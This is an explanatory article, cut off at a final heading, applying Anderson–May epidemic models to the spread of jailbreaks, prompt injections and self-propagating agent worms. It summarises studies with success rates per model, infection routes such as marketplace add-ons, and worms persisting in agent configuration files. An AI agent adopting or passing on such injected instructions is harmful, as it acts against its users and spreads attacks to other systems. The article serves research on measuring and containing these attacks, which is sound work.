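# Anderson and May's epidemic threshold models applied to the spread of AI jailbreaks

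## The Anderson–May theory and what a jailbreak is

The Anderson–May theory is a family of mathematical models of how infections spread through populations of hosts. Roy Anderson, a zoologist, and Robert May, a theoretical ecologist, developed it from 1978 onward. Two quantities are central to its use in public health. The basic reproduction number, written R0, is the average number of new infections that one typical case causes over its whole infectious period when everyone is susceptible. An infection can invade a population when R0 is above one. The herd-immunity threshold is the share of a population that must be immune before each case causes fewer than one new case and the infection stops spreading.

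A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. People post jailbreaks, copy them and try them on other models. AI agents, which are programs in which a model works through a task over many steps, also read text that other agents have written. This resembles contagion, and if the resemblance held in detail, a developer could use the two quantities to estimate whether a new jailbreak would spread and how many systems would need a fix to stop it. Whether it holds depends on what the epidemic equations assume.

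### Forerunners

*How mathematical epidemiology became a field of biology* (Heesterbeek and Roberts, 2015) traces the idea of a threshold to Ronald Ross, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on malaria transmission. Ross saw that malaria could be stopped by pushing the number of mosquitoes per person below a critical level, without killing every mosquito.

In *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, the Edinburgh researchers Kermack and McKendrick (1927) worked out the equivalent for diseases that pass directly from person to person. They wanted to know why epidemics end, and showed that one can end even if susceptible people remain and the germ has not weakened, the two usual explanations. For any given rates of infection, recovery and death, there is a critical population density, and a newly arrived case starts an epidemic only if the population is denser than this. The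 epidemic then grows until the number of people still susceptible has fallen to roughly the critical level, after which it wanes, sometimes with most of the community never infected. The argument covered only communities in which everyone starts out equally susceptible and a single infection gives complete immunity.

The simplest version of their theory is the SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered). Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, complain that people often credit the 1927 paper with this special case and nothing more, when it contains a much more general model in which infectiousness can vary with the time since infection. The special case is enough to show where the threshold comes from. In the notation of Anderson (1991), in *Discussion: The Kermack–McKendrick Epidemic Threshold Theorem*, X is the number of susceptible hosts,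 Y the number infected and Z the number recovered and immune, and each line gives the rate at which one of these numbers changes:

dX/dt = −βXY

dY/dt = βXY − vY

dZ/dt = vY

Here v is the recovery rate, so an infection lasts 1/v on average. The transmission coefficient β combines how often two hosts meet with the chance that a meeting passes on the infection. The product βXY expresses the "mass action" principle that new infections arise in proportion to the number of susceptible hosts multiplied by the number of infected ones, as if hosts were molecules colliding in a gas. The number of infected hosts grows only while βX is larger than v, or equivalently while X is larger than v/β.

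### The equations of 1979

Models in this tradition usually held the size of the host population constant. That is reasonable for measles in a rich country, where the population barely changes during an outbreak, and doubtful for wild animals. Anderson and May (1979), in *Population biology of infectious diseases*, let the population vary, because they wanted to know whether parasites can hold animal numbers down as predators do. Their equations for microparasites (viruses, bacteria and protozoa) that spread by direct contact are:

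dX/dt = a(X + Y + Z) − bX − βXY + γZ

dY/dt = βXY − (α + b + v)Y

dZ/dt = vY − (b + γ)Z

Hosts give birth at rate a, and all newborns are susceptible. Hosts die of causes other than the disease at rate b, and infected hosts also die of the disease at rate α. Infected hosts recover at rate v, and recovered hosts lose immunity at rate γ. If γ is zero, immunity lasts for life, as in an SIR model. If γ is very large, recovered hosts become susceptible again almost at once, as in an SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible).

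The threshold comes out of the middle equation. Both of its terms contain Y, so it can be rewritten as dY/dt = Y[βX − (α + b + v)]. The number of infected hosts rises when the expression in brackets is positive. At the moment an infection arrives nearly everyone is susceptible, so X is close to the whole population N, and the infection can take hold only if N is larger than

N_T = (α + b + v)/β

The threshold host density is the rate at which hosts leave the infected class, by death or recovery, divided by the transmission coefficient. Infections that quickly kill their hosts or clear up need dense populations to persist. Anderson and May also tabulated how the threshold changes with the infection's biology. A long incubation period raises it, while transmission from parent to offspring lowers it, in the extreme case to zero.

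The formula does not include γ, the rate of losing immunity, so how long immunity lasts does not affect whether an infection can invade a population. It does strongly affect what happens afterwards. In a hypothetical human population with a threshold of 380,000 people, Anderson and May found that a disease could halt population growth if immunity lasted less than about 20 years, but only slowed growth if immunity lasted longer.

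Anderson and May tested a version of the model on experiments from the 1920s and 1930s, in which Major Greenwood and colleagues added mice at a steady rate to colonies infected with the bacterium *Pasteurella muris*. The daily rates were 0.006 for natural death, 0.06 for death from disease and 0.04 for recovery. They estimated β at 0.0056 by fitting the model to the population sizes at which the colonies settled, which gives a threshold of 0.106/0.0056, or about 19 mice. With every parameter fixed, the model reproduced the growth of individual colonies over time quite closely. The fit is impressive for such a simple model, but it does not test the threshold itself. A disease-free colony would settle at 19 mice if the experimenters added 0.11 mice a day, but Greenwood's group never added fewer than 0.33 a day, so the experiments did not show whether the disease would die out below the threshold.

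### The basic reproduction number

Heesterbeek and Roberts point out, with some surprise, that R0 does not feature at all in the 1979 papers. George Macdonald had already developed the idea for malaria, and Anderson and May adopted it in a long paper of 1981 on the diseases of insects and other invertebrates, where they called it the "basic reproductive rate". It follows from the 1979 equations in one step. A single infected host among N susceptible ones causes βN new infections per unit of time, and it stays infectious for 1/(α + b + v) on average. Multiplying the two gives

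R0 = βN/(α + b + v) = N/N_T

R0 is above one exactly when the population is above its threshold density. A population at twice the threshold density has an R0 of two.

R0 depends on the population as well as the infection, because it includes both N and the contact rate. It measures new cases per existing case rather than per unit of time, so an infection that doubles every hour can have the same R0 as one that doubles every month. As Anderson explains in his 1991 review, an infection with an R0 below one still causes some further cases before the chain dies out. With an R0 of 0.8, for example, each introduction leads to an average of five cases, including the original. A small cluster is therefore not enough to show whether R0 is above or below one.

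### Herd immunity

Suppose a share p of the population is immune before the infection arrives. Under homogeneous mixing, the assumption that every host is equally likely to meet and to infect every other, a fraction p of the contacts that would have spread the infection now fall on immune hosts. The average number of new infections per case drops from R0 to R0(1 − p). Epidemiologists call this the effective reproduction number: the same average as R0, taken in the population as it now is. It falls below one when

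p > 1 − 1/R0

With an R0 of 4, each case would infect an average of four others in a fully susceptible population. If 75% of people are immune, three of those four infections fail on average, and each case just replaces itself. Above 75%, the infection dwindles. The threshold is 50% for an R0 of 2 and 90% for an R0 of 10, so a very contagious infection can keep spreading even when few people lack immunity.

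Anderson and May spent much of the 1980s turning this formula into advice on vaccination. Anderson reports in his review that blocking measles, mumps, rubella and whooping cough in the United Kingdom would require immunizing between 90 and 95% of children by the age of 12 to 18 months. Under the simple formula, those shares correspond to an R0 between 10 and 20. Advice for real programmes also had to account for factors such as vaccines that fail in some recipients and contact rates that differ between groups. In *Age-related changes in the rate of disease transmission* (1985), Anderson and May examined unequal mixing between age groups and found that models that included it matched the observed trends in England and Wales well. They collected this work in their 1991 textbook, *Infectious Diseases of Humans*.

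An epidemic continues for a while after enough hosts have been through the infection to reach the threshold because, as Diekmann and colleagues stress, many hosts are still infected at that point and go on infecting others. In an unchecked epidemic in a closed population, the fraction s that escapes infection altogether satisfies s = e^(−R0(1 − s)). For an R0 of 4, s is about 2%, so the epidemic infects about 98% of hosts, although immunizing 75% in advance would have prevented it.

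The results so far apply to infections that confer immunity. Hethcote's *Three Basic Epidemiological Models* presents the SIS model, in which recovered hosts become susceptible again, alongside two SIR models, one with births and deaths and one without. In an SIS model with constant population size, the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R0. The same formula gives the herd-immunity threshold, which is the share of hosts that must be immune to prevent an epidemic. With an R0 of 4, 75% of hosts in the SIS model therefore remain infected at any one time, indefinitely. The forecast for jailbreaks depends heavily on whether a "recovered" AI system resembles an SIR host or an SIS host.

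### Counting hosts or counting parasites

The equations above sort hosts into infected and uninfected and ignore how heavily each is infected. This works for microparasites, which multiply so much inside the host that the size of the initial dose soon stops mattering, but not for macroparasites such as parasitic worms and ticks, which multiply slowly or not at all in or on the host. The harm to a person with hookworms, the output of new parasites and the person's resistance all depend on whether there are two worms or two hundred.

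May and Anderson (1979), in *Population biology of infectious diseases*, the companion paper published a week after the first, therefore modelled how many hosts carry no parasites, how many carry one, how many carry two, and so on. Typically a few hosts carry most of the worms, and the paper described this clumping with the negative binomial distribution. In this model, the parasite persists only if an adult worm produces infective offspring faster than adult worms die, whether on their own or along with their host. The host population must also exceed a threshold, which is usually low because worms produce so many offspring.

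With AI systems, one could similarly record only whether a system has been compromised, or count how many different attacks work on it. The first option is enough if a single working attack gives an attacker everything, but it loses most of the information if each attack opens up a different kind of request.

### Does a bigger population mean more contacts?

Under the term βXY, a host in a population twice as large makes twice as many contacts. May and Anderson thought this reasonable for many infections and noted how well it had worked for the mice. For sexually transmitted diseases, they observed, it would require a population that was "astonishingly promiscuous and sexually active". People have a limited number of partners, which May and Anderson wrote as η, and that number does not grow when the city does. What matters is the chance that a given partner is susceptible, X/N, so they replaced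 βXY with βηXY/N. The condition for the disease to persist becomes

βη > α + b + v

and the size of the population has dropped out. There is no threshold density at all, and such infections can persist in sparse populations. Epidemiologists call the first kind of transmission density-dependent and the second frequency-dependent. Malaria is a related case. A mosquito takes a roughly fixed number of bites a week however many people are available, so the condition turns on the ratio of mosquitoes to people.

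As people deploy more AI agents, R0 rises if every new agent adds to the traffic that each existing agent reads, and adding agents alone could push an infection over the threshold. But if each agent reads a fixed number of messages an hour, doubling the number of agents doesn't change R0.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and altered weights

Developers train large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots and agents, to refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons. A jailbreak is input that gets around this training. It does not change the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. After the conversation ends, the model retains no trace of the jailbreak, but the person who typed it still has the text.

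Some jailbreaks work for only one request, so people have little reason to share them. A universal jailbreak works for many different requests, so people can reuse it and pass it on. Universal jailbreaks are therefore the most likely to spread through a population of users like a pathogen, if any do.

In prompt injection, which is a different problem from jailbreaking, an AI system reads instructions hidden in content such as a web page or an email and follows them as if they came from its operator or user. Unlike someone who uses a jailbreak, the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker, and may never know about the attack. The hidden instructions also need not ask for anything forbidden. Forwarding a file is an ordinary task that becomes harmful when an attacker requests it, so a model that refuses every dangerous request could still follow the instructions. If the affected system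 then writes them into something that other systems read, the infection spreads from system to system without a person passing it on. This is much closer to what Anderson and May had in mind than a user pasting text from a forum.

People can also remove a model's refusals by altering its weights. This is mainly an issue for models with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. The altered model complies without any special input. The change lasts as long as the file does and is present in every copy, and the original developer can't repair copies on other people's machines. In the 1979 equations, this means the recovery rate v is zero, and the spread looks more like inheritance from parent to offspring than contagion.

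People sometimes use "jailbreak" for all of these, which does little harm for most purposes but invalidates estimates of a reproduction number. In an invented example, a monitoring group counts 1,000 incidents in a month: 900 downloads of one altered model, 90 conversations in which users pasted in the same shared text, and 10 agents that picked up hidden instructions from other agents' output. Only in the last 10 did one AI system infect another. Dividing this month's total by last month's would give a number that could be mistaken for R0 but mostly measures download traffic. The infections also last for different lengths of time and respond to different remedies, so no single β or v could describe them.

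### The assumptions to be tested

The basic forms of the threshold and the herd-immunity formula rest on six assumptions. Anderson and May relaxed several of them.

1. **Equal contact.** Every host is equally likely to meet every other. If a few hosts account for most of the contacts, an average over all hosts can be badly wrong about whether an infection will spread.

2. **Infection only from infected hosts.** When Y is zero, βXY is zero, and no new case can appear. Anthrax already strains this, because its infective stages survive for a long time outside any host, and May and Anderson added a separate equation for free-living stages of that kind. A jailbreak on a public website also sits outside any host, and two people can invent the same one independently.

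3. **Independent and equal susceptibility.** Susceptible hosts are interchangeable, and the infection of one reveals nothing about whether the next will resist. Thousands of copies of one model may instead all resist a given input or all give way to it.

4. **An unchanging parasite.** The values of α, β and v stay fixed throughout the outbreak. People who share jailbreaks can rewrite them, and they have every reason to do so once a version stops working.

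5. **Lasting immunity.** The formula 1 − 1/R0 counts an immune host as immune for good. If immunity lapses, the immune share drains away and someone has to keep topping it up.

6. **A fixed chance of infection per contact.** The coefficient β contains a single probability that a contact between an infected and a susceptible host transmits the infection. The nearest measurement for AI systems is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated effect. It can differ between models and between requests, and an attacker who fails can simply try again.

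## What would count as a host, an infection and a recovery

Testing those assumptions requires deciding what counts as a host. A host could reasonably be a person who learns a jailbreak and shares it, a deployment on which the jailbreak works, or an agent session that takes in harmful instructions and passes them on. A deployment is one running use of a model, with its own settings, filters and users. An agent session is one run of an AI agent, with its own context and memory.

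For each candidate, R0 is a product of three factors:

R0 = contacts per unit of time × chance of adoption per contact × infectious period

This is the 1979 formula, βN × 1/(α + b + v), in plainer terms. The table gives the nearest equivalent of each term.

| | People | Deployments | Agent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | A person who uses AI models | One running use of a model | One run of an agent |
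| Infection | The person knows a working jailbreak and is willing to share it | A user has got the jailbreak to work there | The session acts on the instructions and can pass them on |
| Contact | Someone reads the sharer's post or message | A user tries the jailbreak | Another session reads this one's output |
| Infectious period | From learning the jailbreak to sharing it for the last time | From the first success to the fix | From adoption to correction, reset or the end of the session |
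| Recovery | The person loses interest, or the jailbreak stops working | The developer or operator blocks the jailbreak | The session drops the instructions, or an operator resets it |
| Immunity | Unclear; lack of interest comes closest | The fix, for as long as it holds | None that lasts |

### People

When people are the hosts, R0 is the number of readers a sharer reaches per day, times the fraction who take up the jailbreak and share it in turn, times the number of days the sharer keeps sharing. The most detailed records are from the early days of chatbots. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreaks that had appeared by December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites or in open datasets. They traced jailbreaks to 803 accounts, of which 632 shared only one. Another 28 accounts kept improving their jailbreaks, an average of nine each,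 for more than 100 days.

That is a partial measurement of the infectious period. The other two factors can't be measured from a forum's records, which show who posted a jailbreak but not who read it, tried it or sent it to a friend. Chatbot companies could see more of this in their logs, but privacy restrictions keep researchers from seeing them. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, therefore reconstructed the daily use of jailbreaks in 2023 from votes on the website JailbreakChat. They assumed that half of all choices came from novices, who picked jailbreaks in proportion to their total votes, and half from experienced users, who picked whatever was gaining votes fastest. These are sensible guesses, but researchers can't use them to estimate the chance of adoption per contact.

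People seek out jailbreaks, unlike measles. Shen and colleagues report that a subreddit for sharing jailbreaks gained 12,800 members in six months. During an epidemic, people slow the spread by avoiding the sick, but people who want a jailbreak look for others who have it, so the contact rate may rise with the jailbreak's appeal. The harm falls mostly on others, so the host has no particular reason to recover.

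### Ideas and rumours

Epidemic models of willing carriers are older than chatbots. Goffman and Newill (1964), in *Generalization of Epidemic Theory*, applied the theory to the transmission of ideas. In their later paper, *Communication and Epidemic Processes* (1967), they argued that it covers any process that transmits information within a population, whether or not the members are human. In their model, as Vitanov and Ausloos (2012), in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion*, explain, scientists do not infect each other directly. Ideas travel through an intermediate host, the written article. In the notation used so far, with a prime (′) for articles, and leaving out new arrivals from outside, the equations for the infected are:

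dY/dt = βXY′ − vY

dY′/dt = β′X′Y − v′Y′

Scientists catch the idea from articles, at a rate that depends on Y′, and articles acquire it from scientists, at a rate that depends on Y. An epidemic can start when

XX′ > (v/β)(v′/β′)

This condition holds exactly when the number of new articles per infected scientist, multiplied by the number of new scientists per infected article, exceeds one. Malaria transmission has the same structure, with mosquitoes in place of articles.

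A posted jailbreak fits this model better than it fits direct contagion. An account that posts once and leaves can still be an important source, because its post continues to attract new sharers. One of the most effective jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection had been online for over 240 days. In an invented example, if each sharer writes 1.2 posts on average and each post attracts two new sharers before it disappears, each sharer leads to 2.4 more, even though hardly anyone posts more than once.

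R0 can be large for something that people want to catch. In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) estimated it for Feynman diagrams, a method of organizing calculations in particle physics that spread after the Second World War. They used historical records to count the physicists who adopted the diagrams in three countries. The best-fitting SIR model gave an R0 of about 12 for the United States, 50 for Japan and 6 for the Soviet Union. Yet the diagrams spread slowly by the standards of disease. In the American estimate, a user surrounded by susceptible colleagues would win over about one of them every two years, and R0 reaches 12 only because the infectious period is about 22 years.

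Those figures are shaky because the American data cover only six years, so the model has to extrapolate a 22-year infectious period. Adding an incubation period raised the best-fitting R0 to 38 for the United States and 150 for Japan, from the same data. The general finding that ideas can have a high R0, because people keep them for a long time, is more believable than the size of the estimates. No immune system clears an idea out of someone's head, and people write ideas down so that they last. A jailbreak also stays in people's files, but it stops being useful when a developer blocks it, which could happen within days. It also requires no apprenticeship, since anyone can copy and paste it, whereas nearly all the early users of Feynman diagrams had repeated personal contact with other users.

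Some of the physicists Bettencourt and colleagues studied preferred rival methods. In the equations, recruitment to a rival idea has the same effect as vaccination, because it removes people from the susceptible class. Someone who already has a working jailbreak may similarly have little use for another.

Rumours depart further from the epidemic model. Daley and Kendall (1964), in *Epidemics and Rumours*, warned that even the qualitative results need not match what the analogy with epidemics suggests. In their model, which Ducasse (2026), in *Propagation of opinions on a network*, restates and extends, people don't recover after a certain time. They stop spreading a rumour when they meet others who already know it. If X is the number of people who have not heard it, Y the number spreading it, Z the number who know it but have stopped, and σ the rate at which such meetings make spreaders stop,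 then

dX/dt = −βXY

dY/dt = βXY − σY(Y + Z)

dZ/dt = σY(Y + Z)

At the start almost nobody knows the rumour, so Y + Z is close to zero and almost nothing makes spreaders stop. The rumour therefore spreads however small β is, which means there is no threshold. It never reaches everyone, but it reaches about 80% of people when β and σ are equal, and still about 18% when σ is ten times β.

Whether jailbreaks have a threshold depends partly on why people stop sharing them. If they stop only because everyone on the forum has already seen the jailbreak, the rumour model applies and jailbreaks can spread without R0 exceeding one. If they also get bored at a steady rate v, regardless of what others know, the term −vY goes back into the second equation and restores the threshold. Shen and colleagues' records show how long accounts kept posting, but not why they stopped.

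The chance of adoption may not be fixed either. In *Universal Behavior in a Generalized Model of Contagion*, Dodds and Watts (2004) let hosts remember past exposures, so several weak exposures can together infect a host when one alone would not. This seems realistic for jailbreaks. JailbreakChat ranked its entries by votes, so a visitor saw the combined verdict of many users at once. It is unclear whether that should count as one exposure or hundreds.

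### Deployments

Suppose instead that the hosts are deployments. The chance of adoption is then the chance that the jailbreak works when a user tries it, which researchers can measure in a laboratory. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) tested nine commercial models against 198 attacks that people had discussed online between January and May 2025. Attacks from the various platforms succeeded about 1 to 3% of the time, and few carried over from one model to another. These averages probably understate the danger from the attacks that matter, because people pass on the ones that work. In 2023, Shen and colleagues found five jailbreaks that succeeded in 95% of attempts on the OpenAI models of the time.

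The contact factor is harder to apply. A chatbot that has complied with a jailbreak does not normally pass it on, because other deployments never see the conversation. Epidemiologists call such a host a dead-end host. People are dead-end hosts for West Nile virus, for example. They can become very ill, but mosquitoes that bite them rarely pick up the virus. If deployments are the only hosts, contacts between them are zero and so is R0, even for a jailbreak that works everywhere. Jailbreaks spread when users find that they work and tell other people, so a usable model would have to include both users and deployments.

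A model that would comply with a certain jailbreak is susceptible, like an unvaccinated child, but it is not infected until someone uses the jailbreak on it. If, in a hypothetical case, 10,000 deployments have the same weakness and nobody has used it yet, there are no infections. A security test that finds the weakness in all 10,000 is an important measure of susceptibility, but it is not evidence of an epidemic.

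Recovery does not fit the model neatly either, because the rate v in the equations describes hosts that recover one at a time, each on its own schedule. The developer of a hosted model can cure every deployment in an afternoon by changing the model, or leave them all infected for months. An average infectious period estimated from past fixes would therefore be of little use for predicting how long the next infection will last.

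### Agent sessions

Agent sessions can infect one another directly, usually with a prompt injection or an unsafe plan rather than a jailbreak in the strict sense. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent, gives the fullest translation of the epidemic terms. The host is an active session, which can be susceptible, exposed (it has received an unsafe plan but not yet acted on it), infected or recovered. The weights do not change, so the same model can be infected in one session and susceptible in another at the same time. Recovery brings no permanent immunity, and a session becomes susceptible again when an operator resets it, so the epidemic model is closer to SIS than to SIR. The report also allows a session to go wrong without contact with an infected one, which the βXY term does not allow.

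When all sessions are alike, Wu and colleagues' R0 is the rate at which an infected session sends its plan to others, divided by the rate at which infected sessions recover or an operator contains them, times the chance that a recipient adopts the plan. They measured only a proxy for that chance, because they counted harmful actions and not whether the recipient would have passed the plan on. Across 20 test tasks, four models took harmful actions in 0–5% of runs on ordinary work and in 40–95% of runs after inheriting another agent's unfinished harmful work. Some runs without harm timed out, so not all of them count as resistance. Wu and colleagues say that measuring the contact and recovery rates still requires experiments on groups of communicating agents. They showed that a file could cross between two supposedly separate agent environments, so contact is possible, but they did not establish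 how often it happens.

Other work fills these gaps with assumptions. *AgentWorm* (2026) measured a success rate of 0.84 for one model but set the number of contacts at five per cycle and the recovery rate at 5% per cycle without observing either. It labels its curves R0 = 4.2, which is 5 × 0.84 and covers only one cycle. At that recovery rate an infection would last 20 cycles on average, so the standard definition, which covers the whole infection, gives 84. The paper's own calculation of the epidemic threshold first converts the figures to continuous rates and gives 21 to 32 across the models tested.

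Simulations can record who infected whom, so researchers have less to guess. In the simulated populations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 43% of the agents infected by time step 30 never infected anyone, although the runs had about 20 steps left. An agent can finish its work, or go unread, before it transmits anything. The typical gap between one infection and the next was 10 steps for every model, mainly because of how often the schedule gave agents a turn. A developer could therefore speed up or slow down the epidemic by changing only the schedule.

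### One parasite or many

Anderson and May counted infected hosts for microparasites and counted the parasites in each host for parasitic worms. An agent session fits the first method because one set of instructions is enough to redirect it, and copies of those instructions then reach other sessions. A deployment also fits fairly well, at least for universal jailbreaks, because a second one adds little for the attacker. The developer still has to block both, however.

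People look more like hosts of worms. Most accounts in Shen and colleagues' data shared one jailbreak and a few handled many, much as a few people carry most of the worms. The number matters for recovery because someone with nine jailbreaks who loses one to a fix still has eight, so it would be wrong for an SIR model to move them into the recovered class. Unlike a heavy load of worms, though, a large collection of jailbreaks does not harm its host.

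It is also unclear what should count as one parasite. Shen and colleagues found 131 groups of similar jailbreaks in their collection, and a fix that blocks one member of a group may well block others. A single update could block nine variants of the same text, but it would probably take several to block nine unrelated jailbreaks. The number of groups a person draws on is therefore probably a better measure of the burden than the number of texts.

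## The case that one reproduction number is enough

Several research groups have modelled attacks on AI agents with the simplest equations in the Anderson–May family, in which all hosts are alike, meet at random and share one R0. These equations suit agents better than people or deployments, because one agent session can infect another directly and a researcher can run thousands of identical sessions. The case for the simple model requires only that R0 be far enough from one that the details don't change whether an attack spreads, even if real agents don't mix at random.

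### Random pairs of agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated agents running LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads images and text. Each agent kept an album of recent images. The infection was an altered image that made its carrier produce a particular harmful text. The texts came from a standard set, minus the few that the model produced without the altered image, so the image was a jailbreak.

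In each round of chat, the simulation split the N agents at random into N/2 questioners and N/2 answerers and paired them off. A questioner carrying the image passed it to a clean answerer with probability β. Answerers never infected questioners. Each carrier lost the image with a probability that the paper writes as γ, but which is called v here to match the earlier equations. If c_t is the share of agents carrying the image in round t, then in a large population

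c_{t+1} = (1 − v)c_t + βc_t(1 − c_t)/2

The first term represents the carriers that keep the image, and the second represents the new carriers. The probability that a given pair has a questioner that carries the image and an answerer that doesn't is c_t(1 − c_t). The 2 is there because there is one pair for every two agents.

While carriers are rare, 1 − c_t is close to one, so their share is multiplied by about 1 − v + β/2 each round. This factor is above one only if β is larger than 2v, in which case the share settles at 1 − 2v/β. If β is 2v or less, the infection dies out however many agents start with it.

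This is the SIS model in discrete time. An early carrier infects β/2 others per round and keeps the image for 1/v rounds on average, so R0 is β/(2v), and the infection settles at the usual level of 1 − 1/R0. Gu and colleagues concluded that any defence that holds β at or below 2v must eventually eliminate the infection, but they left open how to build one.

Time also matters, because an operator has to notice an epidemic before stopping it. In this model, the number of rounds needed to infect a given share of agents grows with the logarithm of the population. If every exposure succeeds and nobody recovers, the number of carriers can grow by at most half in each round, so infecting a billion agents takes only about 17 more rounds than infecting a million. A continuous-time approximation gives about 14.

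The simulations mostly behaved as the equation predicts. Among 256 agents, one of which started with the image, more than 99% had produced the harmful text at least once by round 24. An attacker who had to jailbreak one agent per round would have reached only 32 agents, an eighth of the population, by round 32. In the best-known run, almost all of a million agents were infected before round 32. The abstract describes infection from a single agent, but Gu and colleagues started this run with the image in 1,024 albums to reduce computation. Starting from one agent would probably have produced the same result about 14 to 17 rounds later.

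Gu and colleagues report that the theory fits their simulations, but one variation suggests a limit to that fit. Albums were queues, so each new image pushed out the oldest. In an album with room for two images, a carrier surrounded by clean agents should lose the infection after about four rounds, because it receives a new image only when it answers, which is every other round on average. That makes v about 0.25. If β is close to one, R0 is about 2 and the infection should settle at 50%. The share of agents producing the harmful text instead passed 90% at around round 23, so R0 correctly predicted that the infection would take off but underestimated how far it would spread. Once carriers are common, an agent about to lose the image often receives another copy first, so recovery slows down as the epidemic grows.

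The threshold also describes whether a jailbreak spreads, not whether its carriers produce harmful output. In some runs, weaker versions of the image kept spreading quickly while their carriers stopped producing the exact harmful text. A monitor that counted only harmful outputs would have missed most of the spread.

### Curves that look like epidemics

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) found similar growth with a text-based prompt injection. They simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. The infection reached every agent after 4.7 turns on average in a town of 10 and about 11 in a town of 50, so five times the population took little more than twice as long. Growth was close to exponential at first and slowed as clean agents ran out, following the same S-shaped curve that an SIS model produces.

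One comparison in this experiment seems to show a threshold. The agents recalled only a few memories at a time, and favoured those that their memory system rated as important. A version of the infection rated 10 out of 10 reached everyone, while a version rated about 2 disappeared after three turns. The towns and the meetings were the same, and the main difference was how long an infected agent kept recalling the infection, which was in effect the agent's infectious period. These two widely separated cases show that an infection can fall on either side of the threshold, but they don't locate it, and Lee and Tiwari did not estimate R0.

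Fitting an epidemic curve to the data is a stricter test. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) did this for the spread of alarm, rather than an attack, through a simulated evacuation shelter. The SIS model's typical error in the share of alarmed agents was 7.6 percentage points, against 12.8 for the SIR model. SIS fitted better because alarm levelled off and persisted, as expected if agents that calm down can be alarmed again.

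The paper also tested the mass-action principle by letting new infections depend on a power of the infected share, to see whether several exposures together have a disproportionate effect, as in Dodds and Watts's model. The best-fitting power was close to one and fit no better than a power of one. So in this setting, twice as many alarmed agents caused about twice as many new alarms, at least while most agents were calm. But no single pair of transmission and recovery rates matched both phases of the outbreak, which makes it hard to forecast the rest of an outbreak from rates estimated early.

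Researchers can also measure the reproduction number without the curve, by counting who infected whom. In the 30-agent populations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, where the infection spread through files that agents wrote and read, agents infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. The number fell below one as clean agents ran out, just as R0(1 − p) does when the immune share p rises.

The final-size formula given earlier offers a rough check on these numbers. Adjusted for the three of 30 agents that received the original infected files, it predicts outbreaks of about 57% of agents for a reproduction number of 1.3 and 85% for 2.1. The outbreaks reached 60–80% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 77–97% of those running Kimi-K2.6, and 90–100% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The predictions are fairly close given that the formula ignores who shares files with whom, but they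 are too low for the largest outbreaks. Some clean agents had probably already been infected while the early infections were being counted, which would make 1.3 to 2.1 an underestimate of R0.

Two features of the experiment weaken its support for the simple model. Infections grew roughly linearly, by about one agent every two time steps, rather than exponentially. The designers also built the populations so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach everyone, so a reproduction number above one in these populations is not evidence that it would be above one in a real office.

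### What AgentWorm measured

*AgentWorm* has the most extensive measurements behind a projection of this kind. Its targets were agents on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal AI agents that has more than 40,000 active instances. An OpenClaw agent rereads its configuration files every time it restarts, so a worm that gets into those files remains after a restart.

The experimenters ran 2,250 trials, 50 for each combination of five models, three routes of infection and three harmful tasks. A trial succeeded if the target saved the worm, carried out the harmful task after a restart and passed the worm on. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded.

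| Model | Success on the first attempt | Success within three attempts | Passed the worm on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| GLM-5 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The projection uses the middle column of rates as the chance of infection per contact. This may be too high, because a "contact" here means up to three attempts of up to eight conversational turns each, and an agent in a busy group chat may not get that long. It could also be too low, because an agent can spread the worm without carrying out the harmful task. Kimi-K2.5 often blocked the task but still passed the worm on, like a person who carries a disease without symptoms. The last column is therefore the better measure for a model of spread.

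Success also depended heavily on the route. Add-ons from the platform's public marketplace succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 51% for web pages and 55% for direct messages. For GLM-5, the rates were 90% for add-ons and 39% for each of the other two routes. An average over the three routes is a fair estimate of β only if agents meet the worm by each route equally often, and nobody knows whether they do. On a second platform, Hermes Agent, an adapted version of the marketplace attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% on OpenClaw.

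The experimenters then let the worm travel from agent to agent, in 90 chains of up to five hops.

| Route | Mean chain length | Success per hop | Mean length if success per hop were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4.1 | 0.86 | 3.8 |
| Marketplace add-ons | 4.8 | 0.96 | 4.6 |
| Direct messages | 3.0 | 0.74 | 3.0 |

The last column gives the chain length expected if the first hop succeeds and each later hop succeeds with the probability shown. These lengths are close to the measured ones, which mildly supports treating β as fixed. The paper attributes the shorter chains for direct messages to models slightly rewording the worm each time they pass it on. That may well be happening, but the average length alone does not show that later hops are less likely to succeed than earlier ones.

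Chains have a more basic limitation as evidence about R0, because a chain follows one line of descent and R0 depends on how many others each infected agent infects. This limitation also applies to the chains in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*. Zha and Wang (2026) produced three-hop chains within each of three agent platforms and another that crossed between platforms. They showed that an infection can cross from one kind of software to another, which matters for any model that treats all agents as one population, but they did not measure how many agents each infected agent would reach.

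### Two numbers called R0

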